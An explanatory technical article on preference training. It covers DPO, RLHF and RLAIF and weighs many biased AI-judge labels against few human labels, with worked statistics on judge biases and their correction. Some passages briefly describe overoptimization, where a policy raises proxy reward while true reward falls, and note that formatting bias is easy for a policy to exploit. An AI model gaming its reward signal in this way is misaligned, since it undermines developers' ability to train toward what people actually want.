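# When many biased labels beat few exact ones in policy optimization

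## Preference labels, policies and the two kinds of error

Preference training comes after a language model has learned to continue text and before its release. For each of many prompts, a person or an AI model compares two responses and picks the better one. An algorithm then adjusts the language model to make responses like the chosen ones more likely. Developers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people make the comparisons, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when an AI model does.

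Human preference labels cost dollars per comparison, and annotators disagree with one another. Labels from an AI model cost one to a few cents each, but the model's mistakes tend to run in the same direction. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore buy a few human labels that are right on average or many AI labels that are biased. The better choice depends on how large the bias is and how strongly training optimizes the policy to fit the labels.

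### From comparisons to a reward

A preference comparison has a prompt $x$, two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a label naming the winner. Most methods begin with an assumption about where such labels come from. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between the two scores:

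$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88% of the time. So even a labeller who follows the standard faithfully will pick the worse response fairly often when the rewards are close.

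Nobody observes $r$ directly. The developer estimates it with a reward model $r_\phi$, which in the common design is a language model with one small extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the parameters $\phi$ to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimizing

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all comparisons, where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser. The result is a proxy reward: a score learned from whatever labels were available. The true reward is the score a response would get under the standard the developer actually cares about. Training can only raise the proxy.

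*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Bradley–Terry assumption can lead to overfitting when preferences are nearly deterministic. If one response wins every time, the loss keeps falling as the estimated reward gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. This matters for AI labels because a model can give the same verdict on every repetition, without the disagreement that limits the gap in human labels.

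### From a reward to a policy

The model in training is called the policy, written $\pi$, because for each prompt it amounts to a probability distribution over possible responses. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same model before preference training. Developers do not simply maximize the reward, since the reward model is only accurate near the kind of text it learned from. They charge the policy for moving away:

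$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses that the trained policy produces. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. If training removes half of the reference policy's responses, by probability, and doubles the probability of each that remains, the divergence is $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats. The divergence measures optimization pressure, meaning how far training has moved the policy. The constant $\beta$ sets the penalty per nat.

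The problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took as their starting point:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimal policy reweights each response's reference probability exponentially by its reward. If $\beta = 0.1$ and two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy have rewards 0.2 apart, the optimal policy produces the higher-scoring one $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, times as often. Halving $\beta$ raises the ratio to about 55. The ratio is the same whether the 0.2 difference reflects quality or a mistake in the reward model. Amplifying such mistakes is how training enters overoptimization, the stage when proxy reward still rises while true reward falls.

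Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless. Rafailov and colleagues avoided it by turning the solution around, so that the reward becomes a function of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\Big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\Big]$$

Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute from the comparisons alone, the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

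$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $s_\theta(x,y)$ is the reward that the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, implies for a response. It equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under $\pi_\theta$ to its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with the reward replaced by the policy's own log-probability ratio. DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on sentiment, summarization and dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters, and found it at least as effective as the standard reinforcement learning method of the time.

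If the labels are biased, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss has the same bias, even though DPO doesn't train a separate reward model. The loss gives every pair a weight of one half at the start, but as training goes on, weight shifts towards pairs that the policy still ranks against the label. Some of those are hard cases, and some are pairs where the policy is right and the label is wrong.

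### Gradient steps

Both routes come down to many small changes to the model's parameters $\theta$. Computing the loss on all the data before each change would be wasteful, so the algorithm takes a random batch, works out which direction in parameter space lowers the loss on that batch, and moves a little way:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\, \hat g_t$$

This is a stochastic gradient step, where $\hat g_t$ is the gradient estimated from the batch and $\eta_t$ is the step size. The estimate from any one batch is somewhat off, but the average over batches equals the gradient for the full set of labels in hand, and is guaranteed to be correct only for those labels.

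DPO uses this step as it stands. Reinforcement learning has an extra difficulty, because the policy generates fresh responses as it trains, and one cannot differentiate through the random choice of words. The policy gradient gets round this:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(R(x,y) - b(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

$J$ is the expected reward. Each update samples a response, scores it as $R$, and compares the score with a baseline $b$, such as the average score for that prompt. It then makes the response more likely if it scored above the baseline and less likely if it scored below. The usual implementation includes the KL penalty in $R$.

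Lambert (2025) shows in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a regularly updated textbook, that subtracting the baseline $b(x)$ leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because $b(x)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the policy's own responses. Subtracting it can also make individual gradient estimates vary much less. A term with a known average can therefore be used to reduce noise without adding bias.

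DPO trains on a fixed set of labelled pairs, while reinforcement learning applies the reward model to new responses that the policy generates during training. The further the policy moves, the less these responses resemble the labelled ones.

### Exact and approximate labels

An exact label is a judgement that comes from the standard the developer wants the policy to meet. It may be noisy, but it is right on average. An approximate label is a cheaper judgement whose average differs from that of exact labels. The judge is the AI model or other automatic evaluator that supplies approximate labels.

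Xia and colleagues write $g(y_1,y_2\mid x)$ for the probability that a person prefers the first response and $\tilde g(y_1,y_2\mid x)$ for the probability that the judge does. The judge is biased wherever these probabilities differ. If people and the judge each pick the better response in a pair 80% of the time, the judge has no bias on that pair, though any single verdict from either may be wrong.

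Whether a label is exact depends on what it is meant to measure. Suppose a company wants its assistant to please nurses but hires general-purpose annotators to compare answers. Their labels are exact for what those annotators like but approximate for what nurses like. Automatic checks have the same problem. A unit test runs a program on chosen inputs, compares the output with the right answer, and gives the same result every time. But if no test uses an empty list, a sorting function that crashes on one will pass, so a label that records exactly whether a program passes the tests is only approximate for whether it works.

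*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also lists disagreement between annotators, along with cost and slowness, among the limits of human annotation. A human label can still count as exact despite this disagreement if the annotators come from the right population and the developer wants their average view. If the developer wants expert opinion and the annotators share a misconception, adding more annotators will not correct the error.

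An AI judge typically receives written instructions, the prompt and both responses, then returns a verdict, often after writing out some reasoning. One widely used template includes instructions to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. Judges are still known to favour longer answers, answers placed first and answers from models like themselves. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and synthetic preference data is the reverse.

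### What $20,000 buys

Suppose a developer has \$20,000, an exact label costs \$5 and a judge label costs \$0.05. The developer can buy 4,000 exact labels, 400,000 judge labels, or a mixture, such as 1,000 exact and 300,000 judge labels.

These prices are realistic and, if anything, favor human labels. Lambert estimates that a human preference label in 2026 costs \$1 or more, sometimes above \$10 per prompt, and that AI feedback from a frontier model costs under \$0.01. Five cents per AI label leaves room for a judge that reasons at length or sees each pair in both orders. The resulting ratio of 100 to 1 matches Lambert's figures at the lowest human price.

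Now take one narrow question: how often do people prefer the shorter of two answers? Say the truth is 60%, and the judge, which likes length, picks the shorter answer 54% of the time. For an average of $n$ independent labels,

$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{\text{variance of one label}}{n}$$

Bias is error that stays the same however many labels the developer collects, while variance is random error that shrinks as labels accumulate. With 4,000 exact labels, the estimate lands around 60%, with a typical error of 0.8 percentage points. With 400,000 judge labels, the random error is ten times smaller, at 0.08 points, but the estimate settles on 54%, which is six points too low. An estimate from 67 exact labels, which cost \$335, would have a typical error of about the same size.

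Exact labels are clearly better for this question, but a policy has to learn more than one number. Suppose the answer varies across 1,000 kinds of prompt and nothing learned about one kind carries over to another. The exact budget now gives four labels per kind, with a typical error of about 24 points. The judge budget gives 400 per kind. If the judge's bias is still about six points, the typical total error is around 6.5 points, so the biased labels are now far better.

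Real training falls between these cases because a language model partly generalizes from one prompt to another. How much it generalizes is hard to predict, which is one reason sensible developers disagree about the same judge.

Asking the judge again, or setting its sampling temperature to zero so that it answers consistently, reduces the noise in its verdicts but does not remove its bias. Pooling both kinds of label into one dataset does not remove the bias either. With 1,000 exact and 300,000 judge labels, the pooled estimate in the first example is 54.02%. Xia and colleagues say that simply mixing in a few human comparisons does not generally correct a judge's biases and may even reinforce them. For exact labels to have more influence than their share of the dataset gives them, the calculation must treat them differently from judge labels.

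### From noisy measurements to AI judges

The theory behind learning from unreliable labels is older than machine learning as a field. Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, considered an experimenter who can set a level $x$ and observe a noisy response $y$ whose average, $M(x)$, is unknown. The experimenter wants the level $\theta$ at which the average response equals a target $\alpha$. Their rule was to adjust the level after every observation:

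$$x_{n+1} = x_n + a_n(\alpha - y_n)$$

The method lowers the level when the response is too high and raises it when the response is too low. Robbins and Monro proved that, under fairly mild conditions on $M$ and with bounded responses, the levels converge to $\theta$ if the step sizes $a_n$ satisfy two requirements, as $1/n$ does. The steps must add up to infinity, so that the search can reach the answer from any starting point, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise dies out.

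The stochastic gradient step is this rule in another setting. The gradient is zero at a minimum of the loss, and the algorithm searches for that point using noisy readings of the gradient. One of Robbins and Monro's examples is even closer to preference data. In some biological tests, the experimenter chooses a dose and learns only whether the subject responded. The method still finds the dose at which a given share of subjects respond. Robbins and Monro also allowed the experimenter to average several observations before each adjustment, much as training averages gradients over a batch.

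All this relies on observations that are right on average. Suppose the experimenter seeks the dose at which half the subjects respond, but an assistant records one in ten non-responders as responding. The recorded rate reaches 50% when the real rate is 44%, so the procedure reliably converges on the wrong dose. Smaller steps and more subjects only bring the estimate closer to that dose.

AI feedback brought this old problem to language models on a large scale. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) introduced the name RLAIF and trained an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harms. People wrote a short list of principles, which the model used to criticize and revise its own answers. A feedback model then chose between pairs of answers based on a principle, and its choices replaced human comparisons in an otherwise ordinary RLHF pipeline. Besides lowering costs, this let the developers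 change the objective without collecting new human labels.

AI judges have since moved from labelling datasets to scoring responses during training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) combines rewards from checkable tasks with a "self-critique rubric reward", in which the model evaluates its own outputs. A rubric is a list of criteria, often written for one prompt, that gives the judge something more specific to check than overall quality.

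*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further by replacing the conventional reward model, which needs many human annotations, with rubric-guided judging by the model itself on tasks that rules or test cases can't easily verify. The same network writes and grades the responses, and reinforcement learning improves both skills together. DeepSeek reports better performance with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". The risk is that the model can have the same blind spot when writing and judging, which nothing inside the training loop will expose.

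Developers still use human labels. Lambert describes NVIDIA pipelines that mix purchased human preferences with AI feedback, and reports that the industry often regards human data as a substantial competitive advantage. He recommends trying AI feedback first and expects larger operations to add human feedback later, but notes that no study has settled the right balance across a broad range of tasks. The leading closed laboratories disclose little about the balance they use. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news report from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic disclosed little about how it built Claude Opus 5 beyond some aspects of training and controls, including the use of model-generated data and fine-tuning towards the values in its constitution. AI judges are well documented as being in wide use, but there is little documentation of how much of the training signal for frontier models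 comes from them.

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports a failed attempt to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without checkable answers, in a model built for Indian languages. The developers trained a judge that reasons over two responses, scores the helpfulness of each and ranks them, and then optimized the policy against it. On tasks that called for output in English, the share of responses in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, and the model often copied the Indic source text instead. A 70:30 mix of judge prompts and prompts with an automatic checker also failed. The developers attribute this second failure to filtering, which changed the specified proportions before the data reached training. They left the judge-based stage out of the released model. They had compared the judge with labels from other models, but never with the preferences of people who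 speak the languages.

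## Measuring how and where a judge errs

Before buying 300,000 judge labels, a developer can spend about a tenth of the budget on checking how good they are. The developer builds an audit sample by drawing comparisons at random from those the policy will train on, shuffling the order of the two responses, and collecting an exact label and a judge label for each pair. Neither labeller sees the other's verdict. At the prices above, an audit sample of 400 pairs costs \$2,000 for the exact labels and \$20 for the judge's.

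The sample used to measure a judge's errors has to be random. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026), a paper on language models that label harmful posts, explains that if the model errs more often on risky or widely seen posts, error rates from a convenience sample will be wrong for the full population, and so will any correction based on them. For preference data, public benchmarks and folders of cases that reviewers found interesting are both convenience samples.

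Suppose the judge agrees with the exact label on 300 of the 400 pairs. The standard error of that 75% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{400}} \approx 0.022$$

and the 95% interval is 1.96 times as wide on each side, or 4.2 percentage points. The widest it can get, at 50% agreement, is 4.9 points. Halving the interval takes 1,600 pairs and \$8,000. A type of prompt that makes up a tenth of the sample has only 40 pairs, and its agreement rate is uncertain by 13 points either way. With a harm that occurs once in 1,000 comparisons, two audits in three would contain no example at all.

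### Why agreement misleads

Exact labels are noisy, so even an ideal judge will not agree with all of them. If 90% of people prefer the first of two responses, two random people agree 82% of the time, while a judge that picks that response agrees with a random person 90% of the time. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, as often as people agreed with each other. That result helped make AI judges popular, but a judge that picked the majority's choice on every pair would have agreed with people more often.

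A bigger difficulty is that the same agreement rate can come from harmless errors or damaging ones. Take a judge that follows the exact standard but flips 40% of its labels at random. If people prefer a response with probability $p$, this judge picks it with probability

$$0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$$

With this judge, a preference of 90% becomes 58%, and one of 60% becomes 52%. The margin over 50% is five times smaller, but whatever people prefer still wins more than half the time. When people are close to evenly split, about 25 of these labels carry as much information as one exact label. The 25 labels cost \$1.25 and the exact label costs \$5, so even a judge this poor is the cheaper source of information.

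Suppose a judge always picks the longer response. In every pair, 90% of people prefer the better response, and the better response is longer in 80% of pairs. This judge agrees with the exact labels 74% of the time, compared with 56% for the random flipper. But the length judge ranks a fifth of the pairs backwards, and collecting more of its labels only increases confidence in those wrong rankings.

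Overall agreement can hide a real judge's errors in the same way. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) checked a panel of AI judges against people and found 80.2% agreement overall. On the cases the panel had marked as biased, which were the ones the researchers needed it for, agreement was 43.8%, worse than a coin toss would do on a two-way choice.

Cohen's $\kappa$, a common alternative to raw agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

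$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the chance level. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with expert votes on pairs of answers. Agreement ran from 79% to 85%, while $\kappa$ ran from 0.38 to 0.51. Chance explains only part of that gap. With a chance level of one third, 85% agreement would give a $\kappa$ of 0.78. Most of the rest probably comes from ties, since the agreement figures leave out comparisons that people called a tie.

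Either way, $\kappa$ is one number for all pairs, and it doesn't carry over well from one kind of task to another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and next to last on JudgeBench, where the labels record objective correctness.

### Directional bias

To see where a judge errs, the developer needs to relate its errors to features of the responses. Write $p(z)$ for the probability that the exact label in comparison $z$ favours the first response, and $q(z)$ for the probability that the judge does. Let $X(z)$ be the features of the first response minus those of the second, such as the difference in length. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, define a quantity that amounts to directional bias:

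$$b = \mathbb{E}\big[(q(z) - p(z))\,X(z)\big]$$

It has one component per feature. Swapping the two responses changes the sign of both factors, so the order of the responses does not matter.

A judge can be perfectly calibrated and still have a directional bias. Calibrated means that among all comparisons to which the judge gives 70%, people choose the first response 70% of the time. Consider two kinds of comparison, equally common:

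| The first response is | $X$ (accuracy, length) | Exact probability | Judge probability | Gap times $X$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| more accurate, same length | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.7 | (−0.1, 0) |
| longer, equally accurate | (0, 1) | 0.6 | 0.7 | (0, +0.1) |

The exact probabilities average 0.7, so the judge is calibrated. But $b$ is (−0.05, +0.05), because the judge gives too little credit for accuracy and too much for length. Suppose a Bradley–Terry reward is a weighted sum of the two features. Fitting it to exact labels gives accuracy a weight of 1.39 and length 0.41, so people would choose an accurate short answer over a less accurate long one 73% of the time. Fitting it to the judge's labels gives both features a weight of 0.85, so the two answers tie. Recalibrating the judge's probabilities cannot help, because the judge assigns 0.7 to both kinds of comparison.

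Random flips also produce a nonzero $b$. In this example, flipping 40% of exact labels at random gives $b$ = (−0.12, −0.04), which weakens both weights in roughly equal proportion. A nonzero $b$ is worrying when one weight rises while another falls.

The developer estimates $b$ by subtracting the exact label from the judge label, multiplying by $X$, and averaging over the audit sample. With 400 pairs, the length component of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.024, so the audit would only just detect it. Running the judge many times on each pair and averaging its labels costs little and reduces the standard error to about 0.018. Errors that cancel in a random sample may not cancel if the developer chooses which comparisons to label.

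With dozens of candidate features, a regression is easier to use. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a judge's hidden score for a comparison is a multiple of the human score plus a weighted sum of features. It converts the judge's probabilities into scores, then fits the human labels to those scores and the features. A feature with a nonzero weight shifts the judge's score relative to the human score. The paper starts from 47 features, merges strongly correlated ones, and adjusts for the number of tests. The data are observational, so a weight on length may partly reflect something else that long answers share.

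### Biases that researchers have measured

In 2023, the order of two answers often changed a judge's verdict. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showed both answers to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Claude-v1 24%. All three tended to favour the first answer.

Two 2026 studies share five newer judges, though all date from 2024 or 2025. Norman and colleagues used existing pairs of answers, while Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, built pairs in which the only right verdict was a tie. The length pairs matched an answer with an expanded version about 2.8 times as long. The style pairs had the same content in both answers, but one used markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold text and lists.

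| Judge | Position: distance from 50% (Norman and colleagues) | Length: correlation with verdict (Norman and colleagues) | Length: net preference for longer (Soumik) | Style: net preference for markdown (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | 0.003 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.001 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.008 | 0.004 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.045 | 0.003 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
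| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 0.001 | +0.44 | +0.40 |

A net preference is the share of verdicts for one kind of answer minus the share for the other.

Position bias is now small for many judges but not for all. Across the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, it ranged from 0.002 to 0.192, with Qwen 3 8B the highest. Qwen's verdicts were almost perfectly stable when it judged the same pairs again (reliability 0.992), so repeating the question in the same order would never have exposed the bias. The researchers ran these tests with the models' built-in reasoning switched off, and reasoning might change the results.

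Position bias looks worse on subjective tasks. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared responses that contained advertising, and swapping the order produced inconsistent verdicts 31% of the time on average. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) had judges compare texts that teachers had ranked by difficulty, and found position bias mostly on closely ranked pairs. The direction of the bias has also changed. On a set of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) counted 794 pairs on which Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in both orders, and one on which it chose whichever came first. It estimated a far weaker position effect for GPT-4o-mini, though the two judges had nearly the same position bias on MT-Bench.

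A simple way to handle position bias is to randomize the order of the responses or show the judge both orders, so that its preference for one position favours neither response. If that preference is similar across pairs, it weakens the signal without reversing it, much as random label flips do.

Findings on length bias are less consistent. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by adding a reworded copy of a list that each answer already contained. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. Norman and colleagues find almost no correlation between length and verdict (0.003 for Gemini 2.5 Pro), yet in Soumik's tests Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly prefers expanded answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly prefers the shorter ones. Maia Polo and colleagues tested six judges on 5,000 queries from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous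 models, and found that every judge favoured brevity more than the users did.

These results are compatible because they come from measuring different things. A correlation near zero shows that a judge ignores length on a given set of pairs. If people prefer the longer answers in those pairs, a judge that ignores length is biased against longer answers. Only the gap between the judge and the exact standard matters for training, and none of the tests that leave out human judgments can measure it. A developer who corrects a judge for favoring length may therefore move it further from users' preferences.

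Formatting bias has at least been compared with human choices. On 30 of Soumik's pairs, two annotators chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The fifth, GPT-4o, was close to the annotators at 53%. The sample is small, but Maia Polo and colleagues also found that all six of their judges rewarded bold text more than Arena users did. Of the biases in the table, formatting is probably the easiest for a policy to exploit.

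Evidence that judges favour their own writing has weakened. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people gave it, and Claude-v1 25% higher, but they had too little data to call this a bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) added a control. It measured how often a judge voted for its own answer when that answer was the worse one, then replaced the answer with an equally bad one from another model. If the judge votes for the substitute just as often, its errors come from difficulty with the question rather than a preference for its own work.

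With this control, about half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance. On one set of open-ended questions, Qwen2.5-7B chose its own worse answer 37.6% of the time, only 4.9 points more than the control. The 32-billion-parameter version exceeded the control by 11.9 points, so some bias remains.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the influence of writing style by having ten models each pick 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, 30 times, and then score all the selections. Without author labels, self-preference disappeared once the analysis controlled for the quality of the selections and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. But labeling a selection as the judge's own instead of another model's raised its score by 0.29 to 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of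 which model had made it. Developers can avoid this labeling effect by leaving authorship out of the judge's prompt.

### Correcting a rate with the judge's error rates

Sometimes the developer wants a single rate, such as how often people prefer the shorter answer. In the earlier example the truth was 60% and the judge's figure 54%. Suppose the audit gives these counts:

| | Judge picks shorter | Judge picks longer |
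|---|---|---|
| Person picks shorter | 178 | 62 |
| Person picks longer | 38 | 122 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of the first row on which the judge also picks the shorter answer, 178 out of 240, or 0.74. The false positive rate (FPR) is 38 out of 160, or 0.24. If $\theta$ is the rate among people, the judge's rate is

$$\Theta = \text{TPR}\,\theta + \text{FPR}\,(1-\theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{\Theta - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}} = \frac{0.54-0.24}{0.74-0.24} = 0.60$$

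*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for reporting judge results. The formula removes the bias but adds noise, because the error rates are estimated from only 400 pairs and dividing by 0.5 doubles their noise. Even with unlimited judge labels, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 4.3 points, compared with 2.4 points when using the 400 exact labels alone. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close together. Reusing the rates for another model also assumes that the judge errs in the same way on that model's responses.

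Maximum likelihood uses the data better. It looks for the values of $\theta$, TPR and FPR that make all the labels most probable together:

$$\ell = \sum_{a,b} n_{ab}\log P(a,b) + \tilde n_1 \log\Theta + \tilde n_0\log(1-\Theta)$$

Here $n_{ab}$ are the four counts in the table, $P(a,b)$ are their probabilities (the top left one is $\theta\cdot\text{TPR}$), and $\tilde n_1$ and $\tilde n_0$ count the judge's verdicts on pairs without an exact label. In the example, with 300,000 judge labels, the standard error falls to 2.1 points. That is better than 2.4, but it is a small improvement for \$15,000 of judge labels.

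*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) adds limits on the error rates. It computes a 75% credible interval for each rate from the audit and restricts the fit to values inside it. Here, TPR would stay between about 0.71 and 0.77, and FPR between about 0.20 and 0.28. The intervals narrow as exact labels are added. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe model responses, the limits cut mean squared error by up to about 9%, roughly what 10% more exact labels would achieve. Fitting separate rates for different levels of judge confidence cut the error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when exact labels were scarce.

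Limits that exclude the true rates introduce a bias that more data will not remove. When the outcome is rare, a mistake in the false positive rate causes most of the bias, because nearly all the cases are negatives. The method of Shen and colleagues also handles only yes-or-no labels and estimates one rate at a time. It can show that the judge undercounts preferences for short answers, but not what else the judge gets wrong.

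### When exact labellers disagree

So far each audited pair has had one exact label. This is the most efficient way to estimate an average, because labelling a new pair adds more information than labelling an old one again. But one label per pair doesn't show whether an unusual label is due to a hard pair or an eccentric labeller. A second label on 100 of the 400 pairs costs \$500 and measures how often people disagree.

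If the standard is the average view of a population, the developer should keep the individual votes rather than just the majority verdict. When people split 60 to 40 on a pair of responses, the majority of three votes favors the more popular response 65% of the time, and this figure approaches 100% as more people vote. Majority labels are therefore biased towards the more popular response, and a judge that matched the population exactly would seem too hesitant when measured against these labels.

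*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock et al., 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, models disagreement between labellers directly. Each labeller has an effect drawn from the distribution for their group, either humans or AI judges. The model pulls estimates for labellers with few labels toward their group's average, so one strict person with 20 labels does not distort the result. Further terms show whether some items are harder than others and whether certain labellers differ from their group on certain items.

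In one simulated example, a standard agreement measure fell below zero, which made the grades look random. Subtracting each grader's general tendency to score high or low raised agreement substantially, so the graders had mostly differed in strictness. When one person compares two responses, their strictness cancels out, but their taste still affects the choice. For preference data, the useful model of labeller bias therefore lets each labeller weight features such as length differently.

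If preferences differ between groups, for example because nurses want short answers and doctors want long ones, no statistical model can determine whose labels are exact. The developer has to choose the population, or set each group's weight, before calculating the judge's bias.

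## Deciding whether approximate labels alone are enough

Once the developer has chosen a standard and estimated the judge's bias relative to it, the cheapest plan is to train on judge labels alone. This makes sense when the judge's bias does less damage than the random error in the exact labels that the same money would buy.

Take a single unknown number first, such as how often people prefer the shorter of two answers. Let $s^2$ be the variance of one label, the same for both kinds, and let $b$ be the judge's bias. Adding squared bias and variance, as before, gives the expected squared errors for $n$ exact labels and $N$ judge labels:

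$$E_{\text{exact}} = \frac{s^2}{n}, \qquad E_{\text{judge}} = b^2 + \frac{s^2}{N}$$

Exact labels win once

$$n > \frac{s^2}{b^2 + s^2/N} \approx \frac{s^2}{b^2}$$

where the approximation assumes so many judge labels that only their bias matters. A yes-or-no label has a variance of 0.25 when opinion is evenly split. With a bias of 5 percentage points, break-even comes at 0.25/0.0025 = 100 exact labels, which cost \$500. Beyond that point, no quantity of judge labels can catch up. Because the bias enters squared, a judge half as biased moves break-even to 400 labels, and one twice as biased moves it to 25.

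### Break-even with many directions

A reward model has to learn far more than one number. To keep the algebra simple, suppose the probability that people prefer a response is a weighted sum of $d$ features, such as length, accuracy and tone, which are uncorrelated and scaled to have a variance of 1. Fitting the weights to $n$ exact labels leaves a variance of about $s^2/n$ in each weight. These errors add up, so the predicted probabilities have an expected squared error of $d\,s^2/n$. If the judge's total squared bias over all directions stays at $b^2$, break-even moves to

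$$n^* = \frac{d\,s^2}{b^2}$$

The table gives $n^*$, the number of exact labels at break-even, for $s^2 = 0.25$.

| Independent directions | Bias 0.02 | Bias 0.05 | Bias 0.10 | Bias 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 625 | 100 | 25 | 6 |
| 10 | 6,250 | 1,000 | 250 | 63 |
| 50 | 31,250 | 5,000 | 1,250 | 313 |
| 500 | 312,500 | 50,000 | 12,500 | 3,125 |

The \$20,000 buys either 4,000 exact labels or 400,000 judge labels. With 50 directions and a bias of 0.05, the break-even point is 5,000 exact labels, or \$25,000, so judge labels are the slightly better purchase. Their typical error is 5.0 points, compared with 5.6 for exact labels. Exact labels are much better with five directions (1.8 points against 5.0) and much worse with 500 (17.7 against 5.3). The two options tie at about 40 directions.

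An audit of 400 pairs can't settle a case this close. It measures a bias of 0.05 in one direction with a standard error of about 0.02. If the true bias is 0.03, the break-even point for 50 directions is about 13,900 exact labels, and if it is 0.07, about 2,600. But in a case this close, the wrong choice adds only one to three points of typical error.

Xia and colleagues find a similar dependence without assuming a linear reward. In their bound for a policy trained on both kinds of label, the judge labels contribute an error proportional to $\sqrt{v/N}$, where $v$ measures how complex the set of possible policies is. The square of this error is proportional to $v/N$, which, like $d\,s^2/N$, grows with complexity and shrinks as the number of labels increases.

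The value of $d$ should be the number of independent things a reward model has to learn from the labels, not its parameter count, which can be in the billions. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) trained a single linear layer on top of a frozen Llama 3.1 8B, which represents a text with 4,096 components. If every component needed its own separately learned weight, their 10,000 training pairs would leave a typical error of 32 points. But the fitted rewards ranked 74% to 82% of test pairs correctly, so the effective $d$ is probably much smaller than 4,096.

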